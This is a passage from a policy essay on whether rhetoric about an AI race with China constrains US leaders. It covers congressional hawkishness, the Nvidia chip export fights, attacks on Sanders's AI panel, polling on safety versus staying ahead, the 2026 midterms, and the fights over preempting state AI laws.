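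Kennedy made his first decisions before the September estimate, when an official could still honestly have feared a gap, but he kept building after it, so the timing doesn't settle whether the earlier alarm trapped him. He also resisted Air Force generals who wanted several thousand Minutemen. It seems likely to me that the alarm set a minimum size for the programme, and that Kennedy's own views and uncertainty about Soviet plans explain much of the rest. He wanted a build-up of some size, so he was at most partly trapped.

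A false claim about an AI lead might last longer than the claim of a missile gap did, because there is no agreed way to measure a lead in AI, whereas satellites can photograph launch pads. A politician can usually find some measure on which China is catching up.

### Toughness in Congress

Congress has become tougher on China, and some of its members seem to find a moderate position risky. *The Role of Congress in U.S.-China Relations* (Chivvis and Miller, 2023) found that the number of bills about China rose sixfold between the Congress that began in 2013 and the one that ended in January 2021. In the next Congress, members introduced more bills on China than on the whole Middle East. Mentions of China in the annual defence act rose from 32 in the version for 2018 to 268 in the one for 2023. No later comparable count appears to exist.

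Introducing a bill takes little effort, so if politicians are competing to be tougher on China, we should expect many bills. Between 2020 and 2021, several Republicans proposed authorising war in advance to defend Taiwan or ending the deliberate vagueness of American policy there, but none of these bills reached a vote, even in committee. But Congress has also acted on spending, authorising $11.5 billion in the 2023 defence act for its fund to deter China in the Pacific, when the Pentagon had asked for $6.1 billion.

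Chivvis and Miller, who interviewed congressional staff from both parties, report that moderates were "on the back foot" and worried that voters would see restraint as weak or un-American. Most China bills that came to a vote passed with little or no debate. A few traditional Republicans openly objected to a measure to restrict American investment in China, and Chivvis and Miller suspect that others had concerns but kept quiet. Such silence is the fourth step of outbidding, although it is as hard to interpret here as it was among the European governments that opposed enlargement.

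China's conduct explains part of the change. The bills multiplied after the crackdown in Hong Kong, the mass detention of Uyghurs and the start of the pandemic, and public opinion of China worsened over the same period. But politicians were also watching one another. Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, observed that members of both parties feared being called "soft on China", and that the risk of losing to China seemed to American policymakers to outweigh every other risk from AI.

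In 2026 some members of Congress described the AI contest with China as more than a race. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that no contest matters more for America's future than beating China in AI, according to Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026). Two weeks later he appeared at a think tank with Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Banks called the contest "a moral race" and compared it to a war, in which "you don't give your enemy your best weapons". Mast called America the superhero and China the supervillain.

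Sen. Jim Banks' *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026) reports that Mast also called the race "indefinite". If a race never ends, it is never safe to slow down. He argued that even a six-day lead matters, because a country could use it to find and repair weaknesses in its software before the other side attacked. On that view, almost any delay caused by a safety rule is too long.

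Moderates could still testify before Congress. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a session titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) reported that one witness, Dmitri Alperovitch, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race. Another witness, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, said in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) that China's policymakers were not aiming for AGI, that export controls slow China in the near term but also push it to build its own chips, and that most of America's effort should go elsewhere. He put this advice under the heading "How America Can Win in AI". A witness can say such things more safely than a member of Congress can, because a witness doesn't have to face an opponent in an election.

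### The fight over chip sales

AI chips are the main test of outbidding, because President Trump had proclaimed an AI race with China and then loosened one of the policies most closely tied to it. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. Three months later it allowed the sales again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

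On December 8, 2025, Trump also approved sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, to "approved customers" in China, with the US government to receive 25 percent of the proceeds. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Greenlights Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China Prompting Security Alarms*, Trump said the sales would allow for "continued strong National Security" and that Xi Jinping had responded positively. Rules that followed in January required the chips to be tested in an American laboratory and limited exports to half the number sold in the US.

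Democrats attacked Trump from the hawkish side. Eight senators accused the administration of failing to grasp "the urgency of this contest" and urged Trump to "recommit to preserving American dominance in AI" in Sen. Jack Reed's statement *Reed and Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump's U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*. Trump had used the word "dominance" in his own January 2025 order.

Another group, led by Elizabeth Warren and including Chuck Schumer, did the same to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In a letter that appears in Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Colleagues Press Lutnick on Administration's Decision* (2025), they reminded him that at his confirmation hearing he had said of the Chinese, "let them compete, but stop using our tools to compete with us". One of the signs of entrapment is that opponents quote an official's own race rhetoric, and this letter is one of the clearest examples in AI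 policy.

Republican critics were more careful. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick rather than to Trump. Moolenaar (2025) said he was "fully committed to advancing President Trump's vision for enduring U.S. AI dominance", then warned that the sales would undermine it. This let him oppose the decision without opposing the president. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, was blunter. At a House hearing in January, he called the sales a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

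Most of these critics would probably have objected even without outbidding, though it may have made their language harsher. Warren had joined Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, in calling for tighter export controls in February 2025, ten months before the H200 decision, and Moolenaar had written to Lutnick about the H20 that July. Footnotes in a Senate Banking Committee letter record both. The Democrats were also defending controls that the Biden administration had created.

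Some Republicans defended Trump by arguing that selling China a second-tier chip would keep it dependent on American technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Nvidia's fastest chips, called Blackwell, remained off limits. The argument for selling the weaker chip fits David Sacks's definition of victory, since a sale to China also spreads American technology. The moderate position on chips survived because its supporters could describe it as another way to win the race.

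### What the sales cost Trump

For eleven months Trump paid very little. Members of Congress backed several bills to restrict chip sales, but none of them became law in that time. Two of the main ones work differently:

- The GAIN AI Act, which Banks introduced in November 2025, would give American companies the first chance to buy advanced chips before they go to countries under an arms embargo.
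- The AI Overwatch Act, which Mast introduced that December, would treat chips like weapons. In its first version, the government would have to notify Congress before selling an adversary any chip at least as capable as the H20, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported.

Meanwhile, from December 2025 to May 2026, officials licensed about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, roughly a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked to export. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Nobody has established how many of the chips arrived. The head of the export control bureau pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to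 Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. This hurry suggests that the administration was not afraid of its own race talk.

The bills gained ground in July 2026, when Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Pressure grew much stronger in November, after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Huang resigned, and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting chip exports. Two people told Reuters that White House officials had discussed whether Lutnick should leave (*China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

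Within days the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in the chip controls. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the third quarter. On November 19 Mast, a Republican chairman, used a power that Congress has under export control law to publish the licensing figures, which helped the public check what was sold under a Republican administration.

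On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the first time. Congressional leaders then had the last approval they needed to put three export-control bills into the final defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not passed the defence bill as of December 4. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that Trump would find it hard to veto because he wants the military spending (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). In the same report Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 percent and expected Trump to get something in return.

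The AI Overwatch Act may change less than its supporters suggest. As Faisal describes it, the bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, but the government could still approve H200 sales case by case. Trump's rules already kept Blackwell chips out of China in January. Congress would take away his freedom to loosen the policy further, but it would not reverse the decision that caused the outcry.

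Trump's inconsistency alone doesn't seem to have forced even this much. He had contradicted his race language since December 2025, and his critics pointed it out at once. The new factor in November was a spying scandal, which was easy to follow and had little to do with anything Trump had promised. But the critics had their bills ready when the scandal broke, and framing AI as a race had given both parties a shared reason to support them. This may be a slower form of outbidding, in which tough proposals stall until an event makes them politically risky to oppose.

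When politicians competed to be tougher on China over chips, they demanded more regulation of a very valuable American industry. Such competition is less of a threat to regulation than to proposals that look friendly to Beijing.

### The attacks on Bernie Sanders

On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a discussion at the Capitol on AI as a threat to human existence and the need for international cooperation. He called AI development "a runaway train with no brakes". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), two of the scientists who spoke joined online from China: Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor.

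Attacks on Senator Bernie Sanders began before his panel with Chinese AI experts took place. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash* quoted a conservative commentator who wrote that Sanders was looking to the Chinese Communist Party for leadership on AI. Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel* reported that Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called him a threat to national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, called the approach "crazy". The *Washington Post*'s editorial board, which is not one of the usual conservative critics, judged his "AI cooperation fantasy" dangerous.

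Michael Rosen objected in the Washington Examiner that China is expanding AI without the safeguards that democratic government provides, so its experts are poor guides to responsible development. He also called Sanders a "useful idiot" for authoritarian regimes and suggested that Beijing was working through him to stop Americans from building data centres. A Townhall columnist (2026) wrote that "one might wonder whose side he's really on". Sanders had proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres in March, which made it easier to present both of his positions as favours to China.

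Accusing politicians of working for China makes it riskier for them to support cooperation, because the accusation is about their loyalty. If critics say talks would fail, a senator can respond by describing how to verify an agreement. An accusation of disloyalty is harder to answer, and the accuser doesn't need to know anything about AI to make it.

Sanders nonetheless replied, telling reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones, Semafor reported. He added that competition "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation" to make AI safe. In Krebs and Jackson's terms, he accepted the frame but contested the implication, citing the president as precedent. This was a good reply for people who trust Trump to deal with China, but most of them do not trust Sanders.

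Less than two weeks later, Sanders welcomed the news that Trump and Xi planned to discuss AI risks at their May summit. Bessent soon defended such talks too. In June, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks, he said the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". Negotiating with a government is different from asking its advisers how to regulate, but Bessent could talk about AI risks with China without much political damage, and Sanders could not. This looks like the hawk's advantage, in which a leader known as tough suffers less politically for dealing with a rival.

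The attacks probably did Sanders little harm. Vermont re-elected him comfortably in 2024, he won't face voters again before 2030 if he runs at all, and his supporters are used to hearing him called a communist. Other politicians are the more likely targets. A Democrat in a close race who was considering a similar event could see what attack ads against them would look like.

It is hard to tell whether the attacks deterred anyone. The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Members of Congress may have stayed away because they feared the association, disagreed, or were busy that Wednesday evening.

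## Whether voters punish leaders who put safety before the race

Voters can deter a leader from adopting a safety rule only if enough of them want America to win the AI race, believe the rule would put winning at risk, and care enough to hold it against the leader. Pollsters have often measured the first, seldom the second, and hardly ever the third.

### An experiment with race messages

Only one experiment appears to have tested race messages about AI directly. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran it in June 2018 as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the results, which came out in 2019. The experiment is dated because it came before ChatGPT, the chip controls and official talk of "dominance".

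Everyone in it first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read a short news article:

- The first article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
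- The third gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant "giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". Cooperation could include common safety standards.

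On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The two answers were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so someone who wanted more military AI was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. The article about staying ahead of China barely changed people's answers. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent.

Everyone in the experiment, including the group given no article, had read about an arms race before answering. The results seem to count against the idea that race talk hardens voters, but they only show what a further argument adds once people have heard the race frame, not what the frame does by itself. Participants also weren't asked to judge a politician, and it is unclear why Musk's warning worked when Hawking's did not.

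No newer experiment of this kind seems to exist. In the closest study, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental impact. The positive messages lowered support for regulating AI. So a short message can change opinion on AI regulation, and one about China might too.

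### How much Americans want the lead

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI when pollsters ask about that alone. In late June, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it is for the US to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence" for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important.

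Support for US leadership in AI looked higher in a RAND survey a year before Pew's, mostly because of which answers are counted as support. In spring 2025, 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). Including Pew's "somewhat" group brings its total to 77 percent.

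RAND's questions can't support its conclusion that the public appears to see winning the race as a top national priority, because respondents could give American leadership a 10 without giving up anything else. Competing with China rates lower when people rate several goals side by side. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the same survey, 64 percent of adults and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

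Support for a US lead in AI varies by party and age. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans called it extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent did, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Older Americans vote more, so framing AI as a race probably has more support among voters than among all adults, and more still among Republican primary voters.

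Only 12 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, while 36 percent said China was ahead and 33 percent were not sure. Even Republicans were more likely to say China was ahead, by 30 percent to 17. Voters who think China is ahead can hardly accuse a president of giving up an American lead, but they may be quicker to believe that the United States can't risk any delay.

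Many people may not have thought about how AI will affect competition with China. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey from February and March that asked what impact AI would have on "U.S. competition with China". Forty-three percent expected a negative impact, 5 percent expected a positive one, and 30 percent didn't know, the highest "don't know" share for any of the 13 subjects in the centre's surveys. The 43 percent figure is hard to interpret, because respondents could have meant that AI would help China win or that it would make the rivalry more dangerous. The centre's press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), labels the same item "U.S.-China relations", which is a different subject.

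### How much they want rules

Support for regulation is broader. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, 68 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 22 percent said about the right amount and 8 percent said "too much". Among Republicans, 58 percent said too little, up from 53 percent in the spring. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported in May that only 13 percent of 2024 Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI.

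Those questions mention no drawback, so the answers may partly reflect the appeal of the word "safety". The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried to correct for this in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In July and August 2025, its researchers gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, after experts from both camps had checked the material. They asked about programs that make decisions in areas like hiring and health care. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including that "being so cautious will hurt innovation". Even so, 79 percent wanted such programs to pass a government test before use, and Republicans supported this as strongly as Democrats.

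The researchers also asked about a treaty to ban weapons that fire without human control. One argument against it was essentially the race argument, that if America and its allies limit themselves, enemies who don't will gain the upper hand. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74 percent then backed it anyway (75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats), down from 81 percent in 2024. People can apparently find a race argument convincing and still decide against it. However, these respondents had heard both sides presented calmly, which seldom happens in a campaign.

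In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries, 2,012 of them American. Respondents chose between two made-up proposals that differed in several features at once, which let the researchers work out how much each feature mattered. Each proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Governments or technology firms would write it, and it would apply nationally or internationally.

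Across all seven countries, people chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety. Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety, and they also preferred government rules to company ones. The preference for safety held across the countries even for AI in warfare, where respondents had first read about battlefield advantages as well as risks. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, which suggests that few of them would support or oppose an agreement just because it involved other countries. But the experiment did not mention China, and choosing safety never carried the risk that a rival might get ahead.

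### Wanting both, and paying for one

About 77% of American adults think it is at least somewhat important for the US to lead in AI, and 68% think the government has regulated AI too little. If the two surveys behind these figures describe the same public, at least 45% of adults hold both views, because the two shares add up to 145%.

Voters can consistently want both a safety rule and a US lead in AI. The two wishes conflict only for someone who believes the rule would make the country lose its lead, and most survey questions leave respondents to decide that for themselves.

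Few polls have explicitly asked voters to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes one that did, run by Swartz's employer, Change Research, which polls mainly for Democratic and progressive clients. In April 2026, a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Support was weaker among Republicans, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. When the firm asked about the goals separately in March 2025, majorities had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

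The best evidence on the other side is a Politico poll published in September 2026. In it, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead. Yet in an online poll of 1,007 likely voters the same week, 76 percent said they prioritised safety over innovation, while 12 percent chose innovation (*Trump and AI*, 2026).

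| Poll | What people weighed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | More regulation or less, with no cost mentioned | 68% say the government has done too little |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety or innovation | 76% to 12% for safety |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, or keeping the lead over China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Slowing down and perhaps falling behind, to reduce the risk | Split |

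Support for safety seems to shrink as poll questions become more explicit about what people would have to give up. Giving up "innovation" is more abstract than falling behind, which sounds like losing. In the last two questions, stricter rules also sound like a burden on companies, while slowing down sounds like a burden on the country. Different firms polled different people in different months, which may explain some of the pattern. Still, a politician who proposes a safety rule would want voters to see a choice between safety and innovation, while an opponent would want them to see a choice between safety and falling behind China. Safety has no clear majority when the question is put the second way.

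Some of these numbers come from groups with something to gain. In March 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants copyright protection from AI companies, released a poll in which guardrails and copyright were both more popular than leading China in technology. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that the campaign called the subject "a vote-moving issue". A sponsor can choose favourable questions and withhold unfavourable results, so this poll deserves little weight on its own. But its result agrees with the Associated Press survey, whose sponsors have no such stake.

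None of this measures whether voters punish leaders, but Annenberg's figures allow a rough estimate using the earlier invented example, in which a president breaks even when a third of voters oppose a safety measure. Suppose that everyone who thinks there is already enough or too much regulation would oppose a new rule. Then 30 percent of all adults would oppose it, and the president would come out slightly ahead. Among Republicans, 40 percent would oppose it, and a Republican president would lose about 2 points with them. The size of the reactions is made up, and many people who like the current amount of regulation might not mind a voluntary test. But the difference between the parties is real, so any penalty would fall mainly on Republican leaders.

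Trump's ratings suggest that invoking the race has not won him much support. In mid-September 2026 he rejected a slowdown because of China, and later that month 67 percent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders. *Trump and AI* reports that 77 percent of Republicans approved of his overall performance, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent were unsure about it. People may dislike his AI policy for reasons unrelated to China, such as jobs or data centres. The ratings also don't show whether voters would have approved of him more or less if he had agreed to a slowdown.

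### The November 2026 midterms

Elections are a better test than polls because votes decide who holds office. Two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited money, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and wants federal law to override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

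Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in June, in the Democratic primary for a New York City seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and supported AI rules, so the result doesn't show that voters punished Bores for his position.

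After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the election that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the race.

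On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Politicians who talk about the race often describe data centres as essential to winning it, so these votes come closest to showing that people put something else ahead of the race. The share of adults against new data centres in their own area had risen from 49 percent to 61 percent between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys. But someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may still want it built in another county.

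Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. Transformer judged after the election that AI had decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it has a stake in that conclusion because it supported candidates who wanted safeguards. Most Republicans funded by either network lost, including those Public First supported, so their losses probably owe more to a bad year for Republicans than to anyone's position on AI.

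More basically, the midterms can't isolate the effect of race language because nobody appears to have recorded which candidates used it. Without that record, researchers can't compare candidates who talked about beating China with similar candidates who didn't, or identify those who talked about it and then supported a safety rule. Republicans also used the frame to oppose regulation more than Democrats did, so a simple comparison would mix its effect with the swing against Republicans. And because the networks avoided close contests, they spent least in the campaigns where an attack over China might have changed the result.

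The reporting on the midterms includes no example of a candidate who lost for putting safety before the race. One would expect an example if voters readily punished politicians for this. Its absence is weak evidence that voters don't, since candidates who feared being attacked over it may have kept quiet about safety.

### Donors, party colleagues and experts

Leaders may worry less about the general public than about people who follow AI closely. Among these, donors are the easiest to observe. The founders of Leading the Future modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that had raised a huge fund to reward friends and punish candidates who wanted regulation it opposed. The millions spent against Bores were a warning to other legislators.

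However, Bores was penalized for a policy rather than for inconsistency, since he had broken no promise about a race. There are also donors on both sides, and those who want safeguards spent more in New York. The threat has looked weaker since the election. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and has just over $20 million left, and in October OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

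Party colleagues are a more plausible source of entrapment, because they have heard the race language and many have repeated it. Abiri describes a view common to both parties that any regulation must not hurt America's ability to compete. Republican policymakers also have to consider their party's voters. A majority of those voters told Pew that the lead was extremely or very important, and a primary challenger needs to win over only some of them.

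Well-placed people seem to care somewhat less about safety than the public does. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than others. These respondents were not policymakers, so the result only hints at what people in Washington think. RAND similarly found that people who were more familiar with AI thought American leadership more important, although they were no more worried about China taking the lead.

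Expertise in AI does not always make people more concerned about competition with China. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that machine learning researchers gave "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" an average importance of 1.77 out of 3, the lowest of the 13 issues they rated, while the American public gave it 2.52. The question asked about companies and governments managing the problem, and the researchers may have doubted that they could. National security experts are the most likely to hold a leader to talk of a race, but no survey seems to have asked them whether they would.

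### When politicians misread voters

Voters could also constrain leaders unintentionally, if politicians overestimate how much voters care about the race. Politicians have misjudged voters in this way before. For *Misreading the Public* (1999), Steven Kull and I. M. Destler interviewed policymakers, congressional staff and journalists, many of whom believed that Americans wanted to withdraw from the world after the Cold War, but polls showed solid support for the United Nations and peacekeeping. Kull now directs the Maryland programme that tested arguments about AI.

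David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found the same problem on domestic issues when they asked state legislators and candidates to estimate support for various policies in their own districts. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), they reported that politicians of both parties thought their constituents were much more conservative than they were, and that Republicans were furthest off. One likely reason is that politicians judge opinion by the people who contact them. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that senior congressional staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had a more distorted picture of what constituents wanted.

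Politicians seem likely to misjudge voters on AI policy. Companies that benefit from race talk have lobbied Congress for years, while voters who want safety tests rarely write to their senators about them. Jones sees a disconnect between how people in power approach the race and how voters feel about it. The industry seems to have misjudged the public too. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people despise the data centre buildout. But nobody appears to have asked politicians to guess what voters think about AI and China, which would be the obvious way to find out whether they are wrong.

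Politicians may instead be right that support for safety rules would weaken under attack. In polling, 86 percent of Americans want independent safety standards, but few of them have yet seen an advertisement accusing a supporter of those standards of helping China. Politico's question, which split respondents evenly, may be the better guide to opinion after such a campaign. The midterms could have tested this if the AI networks had run that advertisement in close races. Politicians who misjudged voters should become bolder on AI rules after the 2026 results, but those who fear donors or party colleagues have less reason to change.

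## Race language in fights over US AI regulation

Politicians and companies have invoked China in most of the big American fights over AI rules since 2024, and the side invoking China has lost about as often as it has won. Showing that race language has trapped a leader requires more than a win. At least one of three things must happen: the leader drops a favoured measure and cites the race, opponents quote the leader's own statements about the race, or the leader abandons the race framing and then loses support or has to work hard to explain the change.

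### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made frontier developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or comparable damage.

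Opponents mostly argued that the bill would hurt open-source developers and drive companies out of California. OpenAI added that the federal government should set rules affecting American competitiveness and national security, and Wiener replied that former defence officials supported the bill on security grounds. In August, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom opposing it. *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"* (Thierer, 2025) cites their letter as evidence that even Democrats see the danger of overreach.

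Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people would use them. The veto shows none of the signs of entrapment. Signing the bill would not have broken any promise he had made about beating China, and he had not supported the bill earlier. His wish to protect his state's most valuable industry explains the veto well enough.

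Ro Khanna, one of the eight signatories, pressed Anthropic's Jack Clark ten months later for a deadline on mandatory testing, and nobody seems to have held the letter against him.

### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's budget bill. Abiri writes that supporters of the moratorium warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without it. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that America needed a moratorium "to ensure we win the global AI race". The House passed the bill the next day.

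In the Senate, Ted Cruz championed the moratorium and tied it to federal broadband money. Republican governors and state attorneys general objected. So did Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt", according to PYMNTS. Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a five-year version, but she backed out. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

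Cruz therefore voted against the moratorium he had championed. He had made about as precise a pledge as anyone in AI politics, but hardly anyone seems to have attacked him for the reversal, presumably because everyone knew he had already lost. His vote is weak evidence of what would happen to a senator who changed sides while the outcome was still uncertain.

The other 51 Republicans who voted to strike the provision are better evidence. Supporters had told them the moratorium was necessary to beat China, yet they rejected it and suffered no visible punishment. This counts only moderately against entrapment, because they were leaving the states alone, which Republicans can defend on principle, and none of them had to vote for a safety rule.

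### The December 2025 order against state laws

Republican leaders tried again late in 2025, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and failed again. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win it.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband funding. Trump also wanted Congress to override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

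Trump's words matched his policy here, so they did not constrain him. He had wanted a single, light federal standard for months.

Some Republicans still disagreed with Trump. Byron Donalds, the front-runner for the party's nomination for governor of Florida, said he opposed Trump on preemption, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI the same week and made the race part of the accusation, alleging an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes".

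### Testing before release, and a draft that stalled

Trump's cancelled signing ceremony of May 21, 2026 is still the closest thing to entrapment in these fights. He dropped an order that was ready to sign, citing the US lead over China. The blogger thezvi concluded in *AI #170* that the order was probably dead, except for some work on protecting critical infrastructure.

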